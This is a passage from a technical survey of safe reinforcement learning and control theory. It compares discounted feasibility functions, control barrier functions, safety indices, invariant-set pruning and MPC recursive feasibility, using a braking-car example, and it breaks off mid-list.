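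For the braking car, the equation discounts the braking distance. From 10 m/s, it multiplies the 1.0 m of the first full-braking step by γ, the 0.9 m of the second by γ² and so on, then adds the results. At γ = 0.99 the total is 5.28 m instead of 5.5 m, so the equation accepts cars that will end up as much as 22 cm past the line. At 20 m/s, the discounted distance is 19.53 m and the true distance is 21 m, an error of 1.47 m.

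A stricter threshold, such as F ≤ −0.22, would correct the boundary at 10 m/s but still accept cars at 20 m/s that are about 1.25 m too close. A threshold of −1.47 would be right at 20 m/s but would require about 6.75 m at 10 m/s. Castellano and colleagues object more generally that there is no straightforward way to choose the threshold from γ.

### Discounting towards a constant

Akametalu and colleagues had already rejected the obvious way to discount, which is to multiply the value of h at step t by γᵗ and take the largest result. They reasoned that discounting should make distant events matter less, but multiplying a negative value by γᵗ moves it closer to zero, which makes it larger and more likely to be the maximum.

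They instead limited h to the range from −L to L, where L is usually the largest size h can have in the problem, and shifted it so that it was never negative. In the notation used here, their minimum discounted reward formulation becomes

F(x) = −L + max over t of γᵗ(h(xₜ) + L).

The corresponding one-step equation is F(x) = max{h(x), γF(x′) − (1 − γ)L}. It is a contraction and allows faster methods such as policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

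Fisac and colleagues' equation can be written in the same form, as F(x) = max{h(x), γF(x′) + (1 − γ)h(x)}. It takes a weighted average of the next value and h(x), whereas the equation for the minimum discounted reward averages the next value with −L. Since h(x) is never below −L, Fisac and colleagues' value is always at least as close to the true maximum. With L = 20 m and γ = 0.99, the minimum discounted reward accepts a braking car at 10 m/s from about 3.5 m away.

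A lower threshold can exclude states that violate the constraint within a chosen time. If the first violation comes within T steps, F is above −L(1 − γᵀ), so the set where F is at or below that value contains no such state. For L = 20, γ = 0.99 and T = 10, the threshold is about −1.9. This threshold also excludes some feasible states, such as a car parked 1 m away.

### Keeping the sign and losing the margin

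The form that Akametalu and colleagues rejected has one important advantage. Its equation is

F(x) = max{h(x), γF(x′)}, with the solution F(x) = largest value of γᵗh(xₜ) over all t.

(If the values approach a limit without reaching it, the limit is the solution.) Since γᵗ is positive, multiplying h by it doesn't change the sign of h. So F is positive exactly when some future step violates the constraint, whatever the value of γ.

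The table gives the shortest distance at which each equation accepts a car moving at 10 m/s under full braking. The correct distance is 5.5 m.

| γ | Discounting towards h(x) | Discounting towards −L, with L = 20 m | Discounting towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.72 m | 0 m | 5.5 m |
| 0.99 | 5.28 m | 3.53 m | 5.5 m |
| 0.999 | 5.48 m | 5.30 m | 5.5 m |

Discounting towards zero also satisfies the formal definition of a feasibility function from Yang and colleagues, which requires the right sign, monotonicity and a contraction. The other two discounted equations are monotone contractions but can give the wrong sign. With finitely many states, the equation of Fisac and colleagues satisfies the definition once γ is close enough to 1, but the threshold depends on margins and delays that the designer usually does not know.

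Yang and colleagues replace F with max{F, 0}, but this does not repair a biased function. At γ = 0.9, the equation of Fisac and colleagues gives −1.48 for the car that starts at 5.2 m and overshoots by 0.3 m. Clipping changes that value to 0, which still counts as safe. Replacing h with max{h, 0} before solving the equation avoids this problem, because no negative values remain to offset later violations.

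Both ways of keeping the sign remove the margin. If h is bounded, γᵗh(xₜ) approaches zero over an infinite horizon, so F is zero at every feasible state. Cars parked 1 m and 100 m away get the same value. Outside the feasible region, the value is small when the violation is small or far in the future. A car starting at 5.4 m overshoots by 0.1 m, and at γ = 0.9 its value is 0.035. An error of −0.04 in the value would make this car look safe, and an error of +0.001 would make any feasible state look unsafe.

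Every other one-step contraction has the same loss. Suppose F(x) depends only on h(x) and F(x′), and that one state stays at h = −1 forever while another stays there for N steps and then violates the constraint. As N grows, the contraction brings the second state's value arbitrarily close to the first's. If F has the correct sign, the second value is positive for every N, so the first cannot be negative. The first state is feasible, so its value cannot be positive either and must be zero.

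A finite horizon avoids the problem by using the time remaining as an extra input. With 100 steps left and γ = 0.99, a car parked 1 m away has the value −0.366. The negative sign guarantees safety only for those 100 steps.

### Barrier functions and the 2026 operator

*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines two methods from control theory. Reachability analysis constructs a safe region directly, but its controllers can be too cautious or switch rapidly between extreme actions. Control barrier functions allow smoother control by limiting how fast a function may rise, but a valid one is hard to find for most systems. Choi and colleagues show that their combined function, the control barrier-value function, solves a new differential equation with inequality conditions and gives the same safety guarantee as the original reachability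 function. For systems in which the control and disturbance enter linearly, they compute the control by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* by giving the one-step equation that a learner needs. Their value function has a weight of e^(−λt), where λ is the discount rate, making it the continuous-time version of discounting towards zero. They prove that the equation defines a contraction and that its only solution is the discounted reachability function, over both finite and infinite horizons.

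The decaying weight preserves the sign but does not produce the usual barrier condition. The equation F(x) = max{h(x), γF(x′)} implies F(x′) ≤ F(x)/γ, so at γ = 0.9 a value of −1 would have to fall to −1.11 or lower at the next step and keep falling at every step after that. A barrier condition with the same factor would allow the value to rise from −1 to as high as −0.9. That condition corresponds to weights that grow over time, as in F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)/γ}, which keeps the margin but is not a contraction.

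El-Hajj and colleagues' operator also checks what happens between updates. In their tests, each update covered 0.1 seconds, divided into ten simulation steps. For each sampled state, the program simulated the motion under each of a finite set of actions and recorded the most extreme discounted value along the way. It compared this with the network's discounted value at the end of the interval and trained the network on the best result over all actions. The program used a known model of the system, so the tests did not involve learning from an unknown environment.

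The first test was a double integrator, a point moving along a line with limited acceleration. The point had to reach a target of radius 0.5 in the plane of position and speed. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 16,384 states. Its values closely matched a reference solution computed on a grid. The system can reach the target from anywhere, so this test has no boundary and provides little information about how discounting moves one.

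In the second test, which did have a boundary, a Dubins car (which moves at constant speed and can only steer) had to avoid a circular area. El-Hajj and colleagues compared the learned boundary with one calculated without discounting over a long finite horizon, and the two lined up well in their plots. They report no error figures for either test. The exact discounted function is zero throughout the safe region, so small network errors could shift the plotted zero line considerably.

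The paper's parameter table for the first test gives the discount factor as e^(−λσ) ≈ 0.9512, but the listed values, λ = 1 per second and an update interval σ of 0.1 seconds, give about 0.905. The theory holds for either factor. It does not guarantee that training a neural network will converge, because fitting the network after each update may destroy the contraction property.

### Raising the discount factor during training

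The equation of Fisac and colleagues allows a designer to start with a small γ and raise it towards 1 in stages. Because the equation is a contraction, each stage can start from the previous stage's solution. Raising γ never lowers the exact solution, so the apparent region can only shrink. In a finite problem, this region eventually matches the true feasible region. Rao and colleagues likewise identify the zero boundary with the policy's safe set only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

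Such a schedule approaches the true region from the unsafe side. Until γ is high enough, the apparent region can include states that lead to a violation, so a controller that relies on it during training may enter them. A designer can check a stage by simulating the policy from states just inside the apparent boundary, although a finite simulation can miss later violations.

Learning also becomes slower and more sensitive to errors as γ rises. Guaranteeing a hundredfold cut in the error takes 459 iterations at γ = 0.99, 4,603 at 0.999 and about 46,000 at 0.9999. A constant error in each update can build up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size. A car parked 1 m away has a value of −1, and at γ = 0.999 an error of 1 mm per update is enough to raise that value to 0, which removes the car's entire margin.

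Discounting towards zero leaves the exact boundary the same for every γ, so a schedule for γ changes only the values outside it. For the car that starts at 5.2 m, the value is 0.105 at γ = 0.9 and 0.271 at γ = 0.99. The larger value is easier to distinguish from zero, but errors can also build up to ten times the size at γ = 0.99.

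## Invariant sets: barrier functions, safety indices and explicit sets

The feasibility functions described so far encode a region by taking a sum or maximum over a policy's future. A designer can instead choose a subset of the constrained set and show that every state in the subset has some action that keeps the next state there. Such a subset is called control invariant. A controller that starts in it and always takes one of these actions stays in it, and so never violates the constraint. Proving invariance requires checking only one step from each state.

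Every control invariant set inside the constrained set lies within the maximum feasible region. The maximum feasible region is itself control invariant, because a policy that satisfies the constraint forever from x also does so from the next state x′. It is therefore the largest set a designer could certify.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function B describes such a set as its zero-sublevel set. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues give two conditions for discrete time:

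- If h(x) > 0, then B(x) > 0.
- At every state, some action gives B(x′) ≤ B(x) − α(B(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. A common choice is α(z) = κz with κ between 0 and 1, which makes the second condition B(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)B(x).

To prove invariance, suppose B(x) ≤ 0. Then B(x) ≤ α(B(x)) ≤ 0, so B(x) − α(B(x)) ≤ 0 and therefore B(x′) ≤ 0. The same argument applies at every later state. By the first condition, B ≤ 0 implies h ≤ 0, so the constraint holds at every step.

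The proof uses the second condition only at states where B(x) ≤ 0. Requiring it everywhere also forces the system to return towards the set from outside, which may be impossible. For example, the braking car cannot reverse, so if it stops 0.3 m past the obstacle line, B stays positive and constant, and no function can meet the condition there. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) notes that definitions differ on this point and imposes the condition only inside the set, as do the car examples below.

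For the car, let S(v) be the stopping distance under full braking and let B = S(v) − d. Full braking reduces S(v) and d by the same amount, so B stays constant and the condition holds wherever B ≤ 0. The zero-sublevel set is the maximum feasible region for any κ, but κ determines how fast the car may approach the boundary. Coasting for one step at 10 m/s raises B by 1. With κ = 1, the car may coast from 6.5 m or more. With κ = 0.1, B may rise by only a tenth of its distance from zero, so the car may coast only from 15.5 m or more, and at 10.5 m it must brake at half strength or harder.

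A controller can use the condition as a filter by replacing a proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies it. If a learned policy proposes coasting at 10.5 m, the filter with κ = 0.1 changes the acceleration from 0 to −5 m/s². In continuous time, when the action enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is linear in the action and the filter solves a quadratic program, which is fast. In discrete time, B(x′) can depend nonlinearly on the action. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, showed that the filter must then solve a nonlinear program, which under certain conditions reduces to a quadratic program with quadratic constraints. They applied the method to a simulated two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles.

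A filter can also protect a policy during training. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combined a model-free learner with a barrier-based controller and an online model of the unknown dynamics. The method guarantees safety with high probability, and it kept an inverted pendulum and a car-following system safe throughout training.

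### Why the constraint function often fails as a barrier

The simplest candidate for B is h itself. For the car, h = −d, and its next value is −d + 0.1v whatever the driver does, because braking changes the speed first and the distance one step later. The barrier condition becomes 0.1v ≤ κd, which does not depend on the action. At 4 m and 10 m/s with κ = 0.1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.4, so the condition fails however hard the driver brakes.

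The relative degree of a function is the number of times we must differentiate it before the action appears. The distance has relative degree two, since its first derivative gives speed and its second gives acceleration. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, found the same difficulty in adaptive cruise control, where a car must keep a minimum gap behind another vehicle. The action's coefficient in the barrier condition is zero, so whether the condition holds depends only on the current speeds and gap.

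Their remedy, the high-order control barrier function, adds further constraints until the action appears. They work in continuous time. In one-step form, the construction for the car starts with

F₁(x) = h(x′) − (1 − κ₁)h(x) = 0.1v − κ₁d.

The controller keeps both h and F₁ at or below zero. If both are at most zero at the current state x, the definition of F₁ gives h(x′) ≤ (1 − κ₁)h(x) ≤ 0 at the next state x′. F₁ includes the speed, so the action affects its next value, and the controller can choose an action with F₁(x′) ≤ (1 − κ₂)F₁(x). Both functions are then at most zero at x′. With a relative degree of m, the construction uses m functions. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee covers only states where all m are at most zero.

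For the car, F₁ ≤ 0 means d ≥ 0.1v/κ₁. On the boundary of this set, staying inside requires a deceleration of at least 10κ₁v, but the brakes provide at most 10 m/s². The construction therefore works only at speeds up to 1/κ₁. A smaller κ₁ covers higher speeds but requires more distance at every speed.

| Speed | Maximum feasible region | κ₁ = 0.1 (valid to 10 m/s) | κ₁ = 0.05 (valid to 20 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
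| 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 5 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.5 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 21 m | not certified | 40 m |

Without action limits, the designer could make the set much larger. Xiao and Belta point out that, apart from some edge cases, the designer can choose the α functions so that a given starting state satisfies every inequality. For the car at 4 m and 10 m/s, κ₁ = 0.25 does this, but staying in the set would then require a deceleration of 25 m/s². Xiao and Belta propose scaling down the α functions to avoid such conflicts with the action limits. In their cruise-control simulations with square-root, linear and quadratic functions, the results depended heavily on which function they used.

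The construction also works only if the action has an effect at every relevant state. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the action's coefficient is −z₁, where z₁ is a state variable. The coefficient is zero when z₁ = 0, and no choice of α functions makes the candidate a valid high-order barrier.

### Safety indices

Liu and Tomizuka proposed the safety index in 2014 as a direct recipe for including the derivatives. The index is

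φ = h + k₁ḣ + … + kₙh⁽ⁿ⁾,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and h⁽ⁿ⁾ is its nth derivative. The roots of 1 + k₁s + … + kₙsⁿ = 0 must all be negative real numbers, and the action must appear in the first derivative of φ. For the car, φ = −d + kv with k > 0. Setting k = 1 gives d ≥ v, the same set as the high-order barrier with κ₁ = 0.1.

The feasibility function is max{φ, h}, which guarantees that the certified set lies inside the constrained set. In discrete time, each action must satisfy

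φ(x′) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0},

where η is a small positive number. Inside the set, φ may rise as far as zero in a single step, whereas a barrier with κ below 1 limits each rise. Outside the set, φ must fall by at least η per step until it reaches zero. Suppose the car is 4 m away at 5 m/s, so that φ = 1. Two steps of full braking take φ to 0.5 and then to −0.1, which brings the car back into the set.

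With unlimited actions, these requirements are enough to make the safe set invariant. With limited actions, Yang and colleagues also require that some available action gives φ̇ ≤ 0 whenever φ = 0, a condition they describe as necessary and sufficient. For the car, φ̇ = v + ka, so full braking satisfies the condition only if v ≤ 10k. With k = 1, the condition fails above 10 m/s. For more complicated systems, researchers have formulated the search for suitable coefficients as sum-of-squares programming, a form of optimisation that certifies that polynomials are never negative.

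The designer can also reshape the boundary by replacing h in the index with another function h* that has the same zero-sublevel set. For the car at d ≥ 0, taking h* = −√(20d) and k = 1 gives φ = v − √(20d). Its boundary is the stopping distance, d = v²/20, so in continuous time a well-shaped index recovers the whole maximum feasible region. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the region given by this index is slightly too large. From 5 m and 10 m/s, full braking leads to 4 m and 9 m/s, where φ is about 0.06. Such a shape is harder to justify in more complex systems. According to Yang and colleagues, the zero-sublevel set of max{φ, h} is exactly the feasible region for second-order systems, but no such result exists for nonlinear indices of higher order.

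### Lyapunov functions

Control theorists use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering at a fixed point. A Lyapunov function L is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never rises along a trajectory. Any set of the form L(x) ≤ c is therefore forward invariant. If that set lies inside the constrained set, F = L − c is a feasibility function for the controller.

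*Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes stability as a stricter condition than safety. A drone circling forever can satisfy its constraints without settling anywhere, so a Lyapunov function for a hovering point cannot certify that its flight is safe. The shape of the Lyapunov function L can also exclude safe states. If its sublevel sets are ellipses and the constrained set is a rectangle, the largest ellipse that fits leaves out the corners, even if the drone could fly there safely.

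Some reinforcement-learning methods estimate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the system is guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium. Others apply the idea to cost budgets. For example, Chow and colleagues (2018), whose method Yang and colleagues review, built Lyapunov functions from an undiscounted cost value function.

### Grids, polytopes and pruning

A program can also store a set explicitly. The simplest format is a grid that marks each cell as inside or outside the set. It can represent any shape to within the cell size, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

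A polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, takes much less memory because it is a list of linear inequalities. It suits linear systems with convex limits on the action. If the polytope is bounded, one only has to check its corners. Any other point is a weighted average of corners, and applying the same weighted average to the corners' safe actions leads to a weighted average of their next states, which is again inside the polytope. For the stepped car at speeds between 0 and 10 m/s, the maximum feasible region consists of the states that satisfy ten inequalities,

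d ≥ 0.1[(n + 1)v − n(n + 1)/2] for n = 0, 1, …, 9.

Each inequality holds if the car would still be short of the line after n + 1 steps of full braking. The last one, d ≥ v − 4.5, gives the familiar minimum of 5.5 m at 10 m/s.

If the number of states is finite, a program can find the largest control invariant set by pruning. It starts with all states that satisfy the constraint, removes every state whose actions all lead outside the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, a cart's distance to an obstacle might be a whole number from 0 to 6 and its speed a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step, the distance falls by the current speed, and the cart then either keeps its speed or reduces it by 1. A stationary cart remains stationary. The table shows the round in which pruning removes each state.

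| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 1 | 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | stays |

At distance 5 and speed 3, the next distance is 2 and the next speed is 2 or 3. Pruning removes both possible next states in the first two rounds, so it removes the current state in the third. A fourth round removes nothing, which leaves 18 of the 28 states. The number of the round in which a state is removed equals the number of steps the best policy can delay the violation, so the optimal constraint decay function at that state is γ raised to that number.

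Pruning also shows which actions remain safe. At distance 4 and speed 2, braking leads to a surviving state but coasting does not, so the learner must brake. At distance 5 and the same speed, it may brake or coast.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies this method to a simulated aircraft. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The hard constraints limit dynamic pressure, structural load and heating, and keep the speed between Mach 4 and Mach 15. The program divides the state space into about 10,000 cells and considers 20 actions, combining five angles of attack with four throttle levels. It prunes every cell where no action both satisfies the hard constraints and leads to a surviving cell.

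The learner then used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each cell. It considered only the surviving actions, both when choosing an action and when estimating the value of the next cell. Without the restriction on value estimates, a high estimate for a forbidden action could make a cell look better than it is. In the plotted run, the aircraft started with its flight-path angle outside the desired range, recovered towards cruise at 35,000 m and 2,500 m/s, and violated no hard constraint.

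The invariance proof applies to the grid model, not to the continuous aircraft model. Rastgoftar checked the actions at one representative point in each cell, and other points in the cell may behave differently. For the braking car, a cell from 5 to 6 m at 10 m/s would pass the check if its representative point were 5.5 m, although a car at 5.2 m cannot stop in time. When describing the simulation, Rastgoftar also gives a stricter pruning rule than the one in the paper's definition. It removes any cell that cannot reach a designated goal set through safe actions, even if the aircraft could fly safely forever from that cell.

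### Learning a barrier

When nobody can write down a good barrier function, one can be learned from data. *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* (Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues, 2020) treated this as classification. A simulated robot collected safe and unsafe states with a laser scanner, and a support vector machine classifier found a boundary between them.

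The training loss for a neural barrier certificate usually has three parts. It penalises positive values of B at states labelled safe, non-positive values at states labelled unsafe, and transitions in which B rises faster than the barrier condition permits. The third part is needed because separating safe examples from unsafe ones does not make a set invariant. Action limits can still make the barrier condition impossible to satisfy at states the training data missed. In work from 2023 that Yang and colleagues review, a critic searches for such states and a learner changes the barrier to eliminate them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a neural controller and formally verifying a neural barrier certificate for it.

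A barrier is hard to learn without a policy that respects it, and such a policy is hard to learn without a barrier. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, learned both together, without a model of the dynamics. They used a safety index of the form

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ,

where d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min is the minimum safe distance, and the learner adjusts σ, n and k. The loss is the average amount by which φ(x′) exceeds max{φ(x) − η, 0}. The policy maximises reward subject to the same inequality, with a separate penalty weight for each state. Where no action can satisfy the inequality, the weight rises to its cap, and the penalty then shows that the index itself needs to change.

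The policy learns fastest, the penalty weights more slowly and the index slowest, so that each part can adapt to the slower ones. Ma and colleagues proved that this process converges to a local optimum under assumptions about smoothness and learning rates. The loss alone would not penalize a constant negative function, which classifies every state as safe and never rises. The form of the index and the values allowed for σ, n and k must therefore link the index to the real constraint.

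Ma and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds. Only this method reached zero violations in every environment. A hand-designed index failed in environments with larger obstacles, and methods based on a cost budget of zero did not eliminate violations in any environment. Reward was comparable in object-pushing tasks but lower in goal-reaching tasks. In a simpler collision-avoidance problem, they compared the learned set with a numerically computed maximum feasible region. The hand-designed index had included states from which a collision was unavoidable. Learning removed these states, but the resulting set was smaller than the maximum. They attribute the gap partly to the limited form of the index and partly to the pursuit of reward.

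Labels can cause a similar loss. If they come from expert demonstrations, the learner has no evidence about safe states the expert never visited. If they come from h, a car at 4 m and 10 m/s is labeled safe although it will crash, and that label conflicts with the invariance condition. *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) obtains better labels from the constraint decay function. Its algorithm alternates between identifying the current policy's feasible region and expanding it, and then trains the barrier on labels from the resulting function.

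The decay function is flat inside the region, but a barrier trained on its labels can vary smoothly and indicate that the boundary is near before the system reaches it. Yang and colleagues report near-zero violations in their experiments, with performance similar to or better than that of the baselines. Any errors in the learned decay function carry over to the labels, so the method shifts part of the difficulty to estimating that function.

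### Certifying more of the maximum region

The main weakness of invariant sets is that a valid certificate may cover only a small part of the maximum feasible region, because the barrier conditions do not favor larger sets. For the car, the set of all parked positions in front of the obstacle is control invariant, and so is the larger set of all states from which full braking stops the car in time. A controller confined to a small set gives up reward and may have no certified action in safe states outside that set.

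One response is to start with a small set and enlarge it. In *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) began with a conservative hand-designed barrier and trained a network to estimate the difference between that barrier and one covering more of the safe set. A predictive controller kept the system safe during training. They tested the method on a second-order integrator and a ball balanced on a beam.

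Another option is to combine several certified sets. If B₁ and B₂ are barriers with the same κ, then so is min{B₁, B₂}, whose zero-sublevel set is the union of theirs. At each state, the controller takes the action that works for the barrier with the smaller value. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) uses several backup policies to build an invariant set, because a set based on one backup policy is often conservative. In the car example, the smallest certified distance at 10 m/s is 10.5 m with half braking alone, and 5.5 m when full braking is added as a second backup.

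A union of sets helps only if the sets have useful shapes. Each linear high-order barrier for the car requires d ≥ 0.1v/κ₁ and works up to a speed of 1/κ₁. The union of all these sets requires d ≥ 0.1v², so the car still needs d ≥ 10 m at 10 m/s.

In continuous time, unions are a problem because the standard definition requires a continuously differentiable barrier, and min{B₁, B₂} usually has a kink where the two functions cross. According to Hirsch and colleagues, no continuously differentiable barrier can certify even the interior of a square. Their viscosity barrier functions can have kinks. Where B has no well-defined slope, the barrier condition applies to the slopes of smooth functions that touch B from below. No smooth function can touch the minimum of two barriers from below at a kink, so the kink adds no condition and the union remains certified. Locally uniform limits of viscosity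 barriers are also viscosity barriers.

These functions are provably exactly the continuous ones that guarantee both invariance and a limit on how fast the system approaches the boundary. After clipping, they are also exactly the control barrier-value functions that do not change with the time horizon, which connects barriers to reachability analysis. The guarantee covers only states strictly inside the set, because in continuous time even an ordinary barrier does not always make the boundary safe.

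This connection suggests that one could obtain a barrier for the largest possible set by starting from the constraint function, computing the control barrier-value function over longer and longer horizons, and taking the limit. Hirsch and colleagues expect the limit to be a viscosity barrier for the largest control invariant subset, but leave a precise proof to future work. The method also requires a model of the dynamics and, on a grid, has the same exponential growth in computation as any other explicit set.

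Yang and colleagues recommend invariant sets for low-dimensional systems with known dynamics, and functions that aggregate future constraints for larger systems or those with unknown dynamics. They associate invariant sets with strict guarantees and the aggregating functions with approximation errors. But a neural barrier also has approximation errors. If training checked its conditions only at sampled states, its zero-sublevel set may not be invariant. A strict guarantee then requires formal verification that covers the states between the samples.

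## Which constraint the optimiser should be given

Whatever function encodes a region, it affects the policy only through the constraint that the optimiser enforces during planning or training. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues separate the real constraint, h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every future step, from the constraint that the designer actually gives the optimiser,

g(xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, …, n,

where x₀ is the current state and x₁, x₂ and so on are predicted states. They call this the virtual-time constraint because it applies to a prediction, not to the path the system goes on to take. The task fixes h, but the designer chooses g and the horizon n. The one requirement is that g(x₀) ≤ 0 must imply h(x₀) ≤ 0.

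In model predictive control, the planned path can differ from the actual one even when the model is exact. The controller plans a short sequence of actions at each step, carries out the first and then plans again. In one of the tutorial's braking runs, it planned five steps ahead. Its plans at steps 2 and 3 differed from the path the car later took because they did not account for constraints more than five steps ahead. From step 4 the plans matched the path, but by then the controller was braking as hard as it could and a collision was unavoidable.

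### Feasible now and feasible for ever

Yang and colleagues define two kinds of feasibility, each for states and for policies:

- A state is **initially feasible** if at least one policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint from it.
- A policy is initially feasible in a state if that policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint from there.
- A state is **endlessly feasible** if it is initially feasible and every later state is too, whichever initially feasible policy the controller uses at each step.
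- A policy is endlessly feasible in a state if it satisfies the virtual-time constraint there and at every later state it reaches.

Each definition gives a region. Many policies may satisfy the constraint, and the reward determines which one the optimiser picks. An endlessly feasible state is safe whichever of these policies is picked, and therefore under any reward.

Suppose the optimiser only has to keep the braking car's distance at zero or above for the next five steps. At 10 m/s, full braking covers 4.0 m in that time, so every state at 4.0 m or farther is initially feasible, although the car needs 5.5 m to stop. From 20 m, the controller may coast at every step until the car is 4.0 m away. The car must then brake fully, which takes it to 3.0 m and 9 m/s, where no plan avoids the obstacle for five more steps. The state at 20 m is therefore not endlessly feasible, although it is well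 inside the maximum feasible region.

| Horizon n | Shortest initially feasible distance at 10 m/s | Highest speed at which the whole maximum region is endlessly feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0 m/s |
| 2 | 1.9 m | 1 m/s |
| 5 | 4.0 m | 4 m/s |
| 10 | 5.5 m | 9 m/s |

With ten steps, the initially feasible distance at 10 m/s is correct, but the constraint still allows a car at 6.45 m to coast to 5.45 m, because nine further steps of full braking cover only 5.4 m. The car then cannot stop in time.

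### The older idea of recursive feasibility

Predictive control has a similar concept called recursive feasibility. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) defines it as a guarantee that if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do too, assuming no disturbances or modelling errors. *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, 2014) calls a set recursively feasible if the predictive controller itself never leaves it. The largest such set is the endlessly feasible region of that controller's policy. Endless feasibility of a state is stricter, because it covers every policy that satisfies the constraint.

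Reinforcement learning needs the definitions for policies because a partly trained policy may violate the constraint it is being trained to satisfy. A predictive controller, by contrast, finds an action that satisfies its constraint whenever one exists, provided its solver works.

Engineers usually obtain recursive feasibility in one of two ways. The first is to add a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a control invariant set. According to *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a small terminal set shrinks the set of states from which a plan exists, while using the largest control invariant set keeps it as large as possible. If each plan must end with the car stationary, then at 10 m/s no five-step plan exists, but a ten-step plan exists from 5.5 m.

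The second way to get recursive feasibility is to use a long horizon. Boccia and colleagues note that without a terminal constraint, the initially feasible region shrinks as the horizon grows but always contains the viability kernel. For linear systems with convex constraints, they prove that a long enough horizon gives recursive feasibility on any closed, bounded set strictly inside the kernel. The horizon needed depends on how close that set comes to the kernel's boundary.

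Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, added a weighted tail to the planning cost. Raising the weight enlarges the region they can certify. With enough weight, the region includes any given state that the controller can steer close to the target within its horizon.

### How the regions fit together

Yang and colleagues prove four containments:

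1. The endlessly feasible region lies inside the initially feasible region, which lies inside the constrained set.
2. For any policy, its endlessly feasible region lies inside its initially feasible region, which lies inside the initially feasible region of the constraint.
3. Any policy's endlessly feasible region lies inside the maximum feasible region.
4. If a policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint wherever any policy can, its endlessly feasible region contains that of the constraint.

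The third makes it safe to use a policy in its endlessly feasible region. To prove it, suppose π is endlessly feasible in x. Then π satisfies the virtual-time constraint at every state on its path from x. Since g(x₀) ≤ 0 implies h(x₀) ≤ 0, π also satisfies the real constraint at those states. So at least one policy satisfies the real constraint for ever from x, which puts x in the maximum feasible region.

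The fourth gives a minimum size for the region. Let x be endlessly feasible and let π satisfy the constraint wherever possible. Then π is initially feasible in x. Endless feasibility applies to all such policies, so the next state under π is initially feasible too. π satisfies the constraint there as well, and the same argument applies at every later step.

An optimal policy for the virtual-time problem meets the condition in the fourth result, because it solves the problem wherever a solution exists. The policy's endlessly feasible region therefore contains the constraint's endlessly feasible region and lies inside the constraint's initially feasible region. If the constraint's two regions are equal, checking whether the planning problem is feasible in the current state is enough to tell whether it will stay feasible under that policy. The ideal constraint makes both regions equal to the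 maximum feasible region.

### Why a weaker constraint makes fewer states safe

Constraint A is weaker than constraint B if every policy that satisfies B from a given state also satisfies A. Replacing B with A makes more states initially feasible, but Yang and colleagues prove that it makes fewer states endlessly feasible, as long as neither constraint is stricter than the real one. The maximum feasible region lies inside every initially feasible region and contains every endlessly feasible one.

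To see why, let A be weaker than B, and start from a state that is endlessly feasible under A. Suppose the controller always uses policies that satisfy B. These policies also satisfy A, so every state they reach is still endlessly feasible under A and therefore lies in the maximum feasible region. From each of these states, some policy satisfies the real constraint for ever. That policy also satisfies B, because B is no stricter than the real constraint. The optimiser can therefore always satisfy B, so the starting state is endlessly feasible under B too.

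Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, tested a weak constraint on a simulated robot with limited acceleration, which had to cross a 10-metre square containing ten randomly placed obstacles. The optimiser only had to keep the robot's predicted position clear of obstacles two 0.01-second steps ahead. The robot collided in 87–93% of trials, depending on its speed limit, yet the optimiser never reported the constraint as infeasible. For a robot that could change its velocity instantly, a one-step constraint prevented every collision. Success on such a robot is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on robots with inertia.

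For constraints stricter than the real one, no such ordering holds. Consider three for the braking car, each stricter than the one before:

- The plan must satisfy the real constraint for ever, and the car must be at least 1 m away now.
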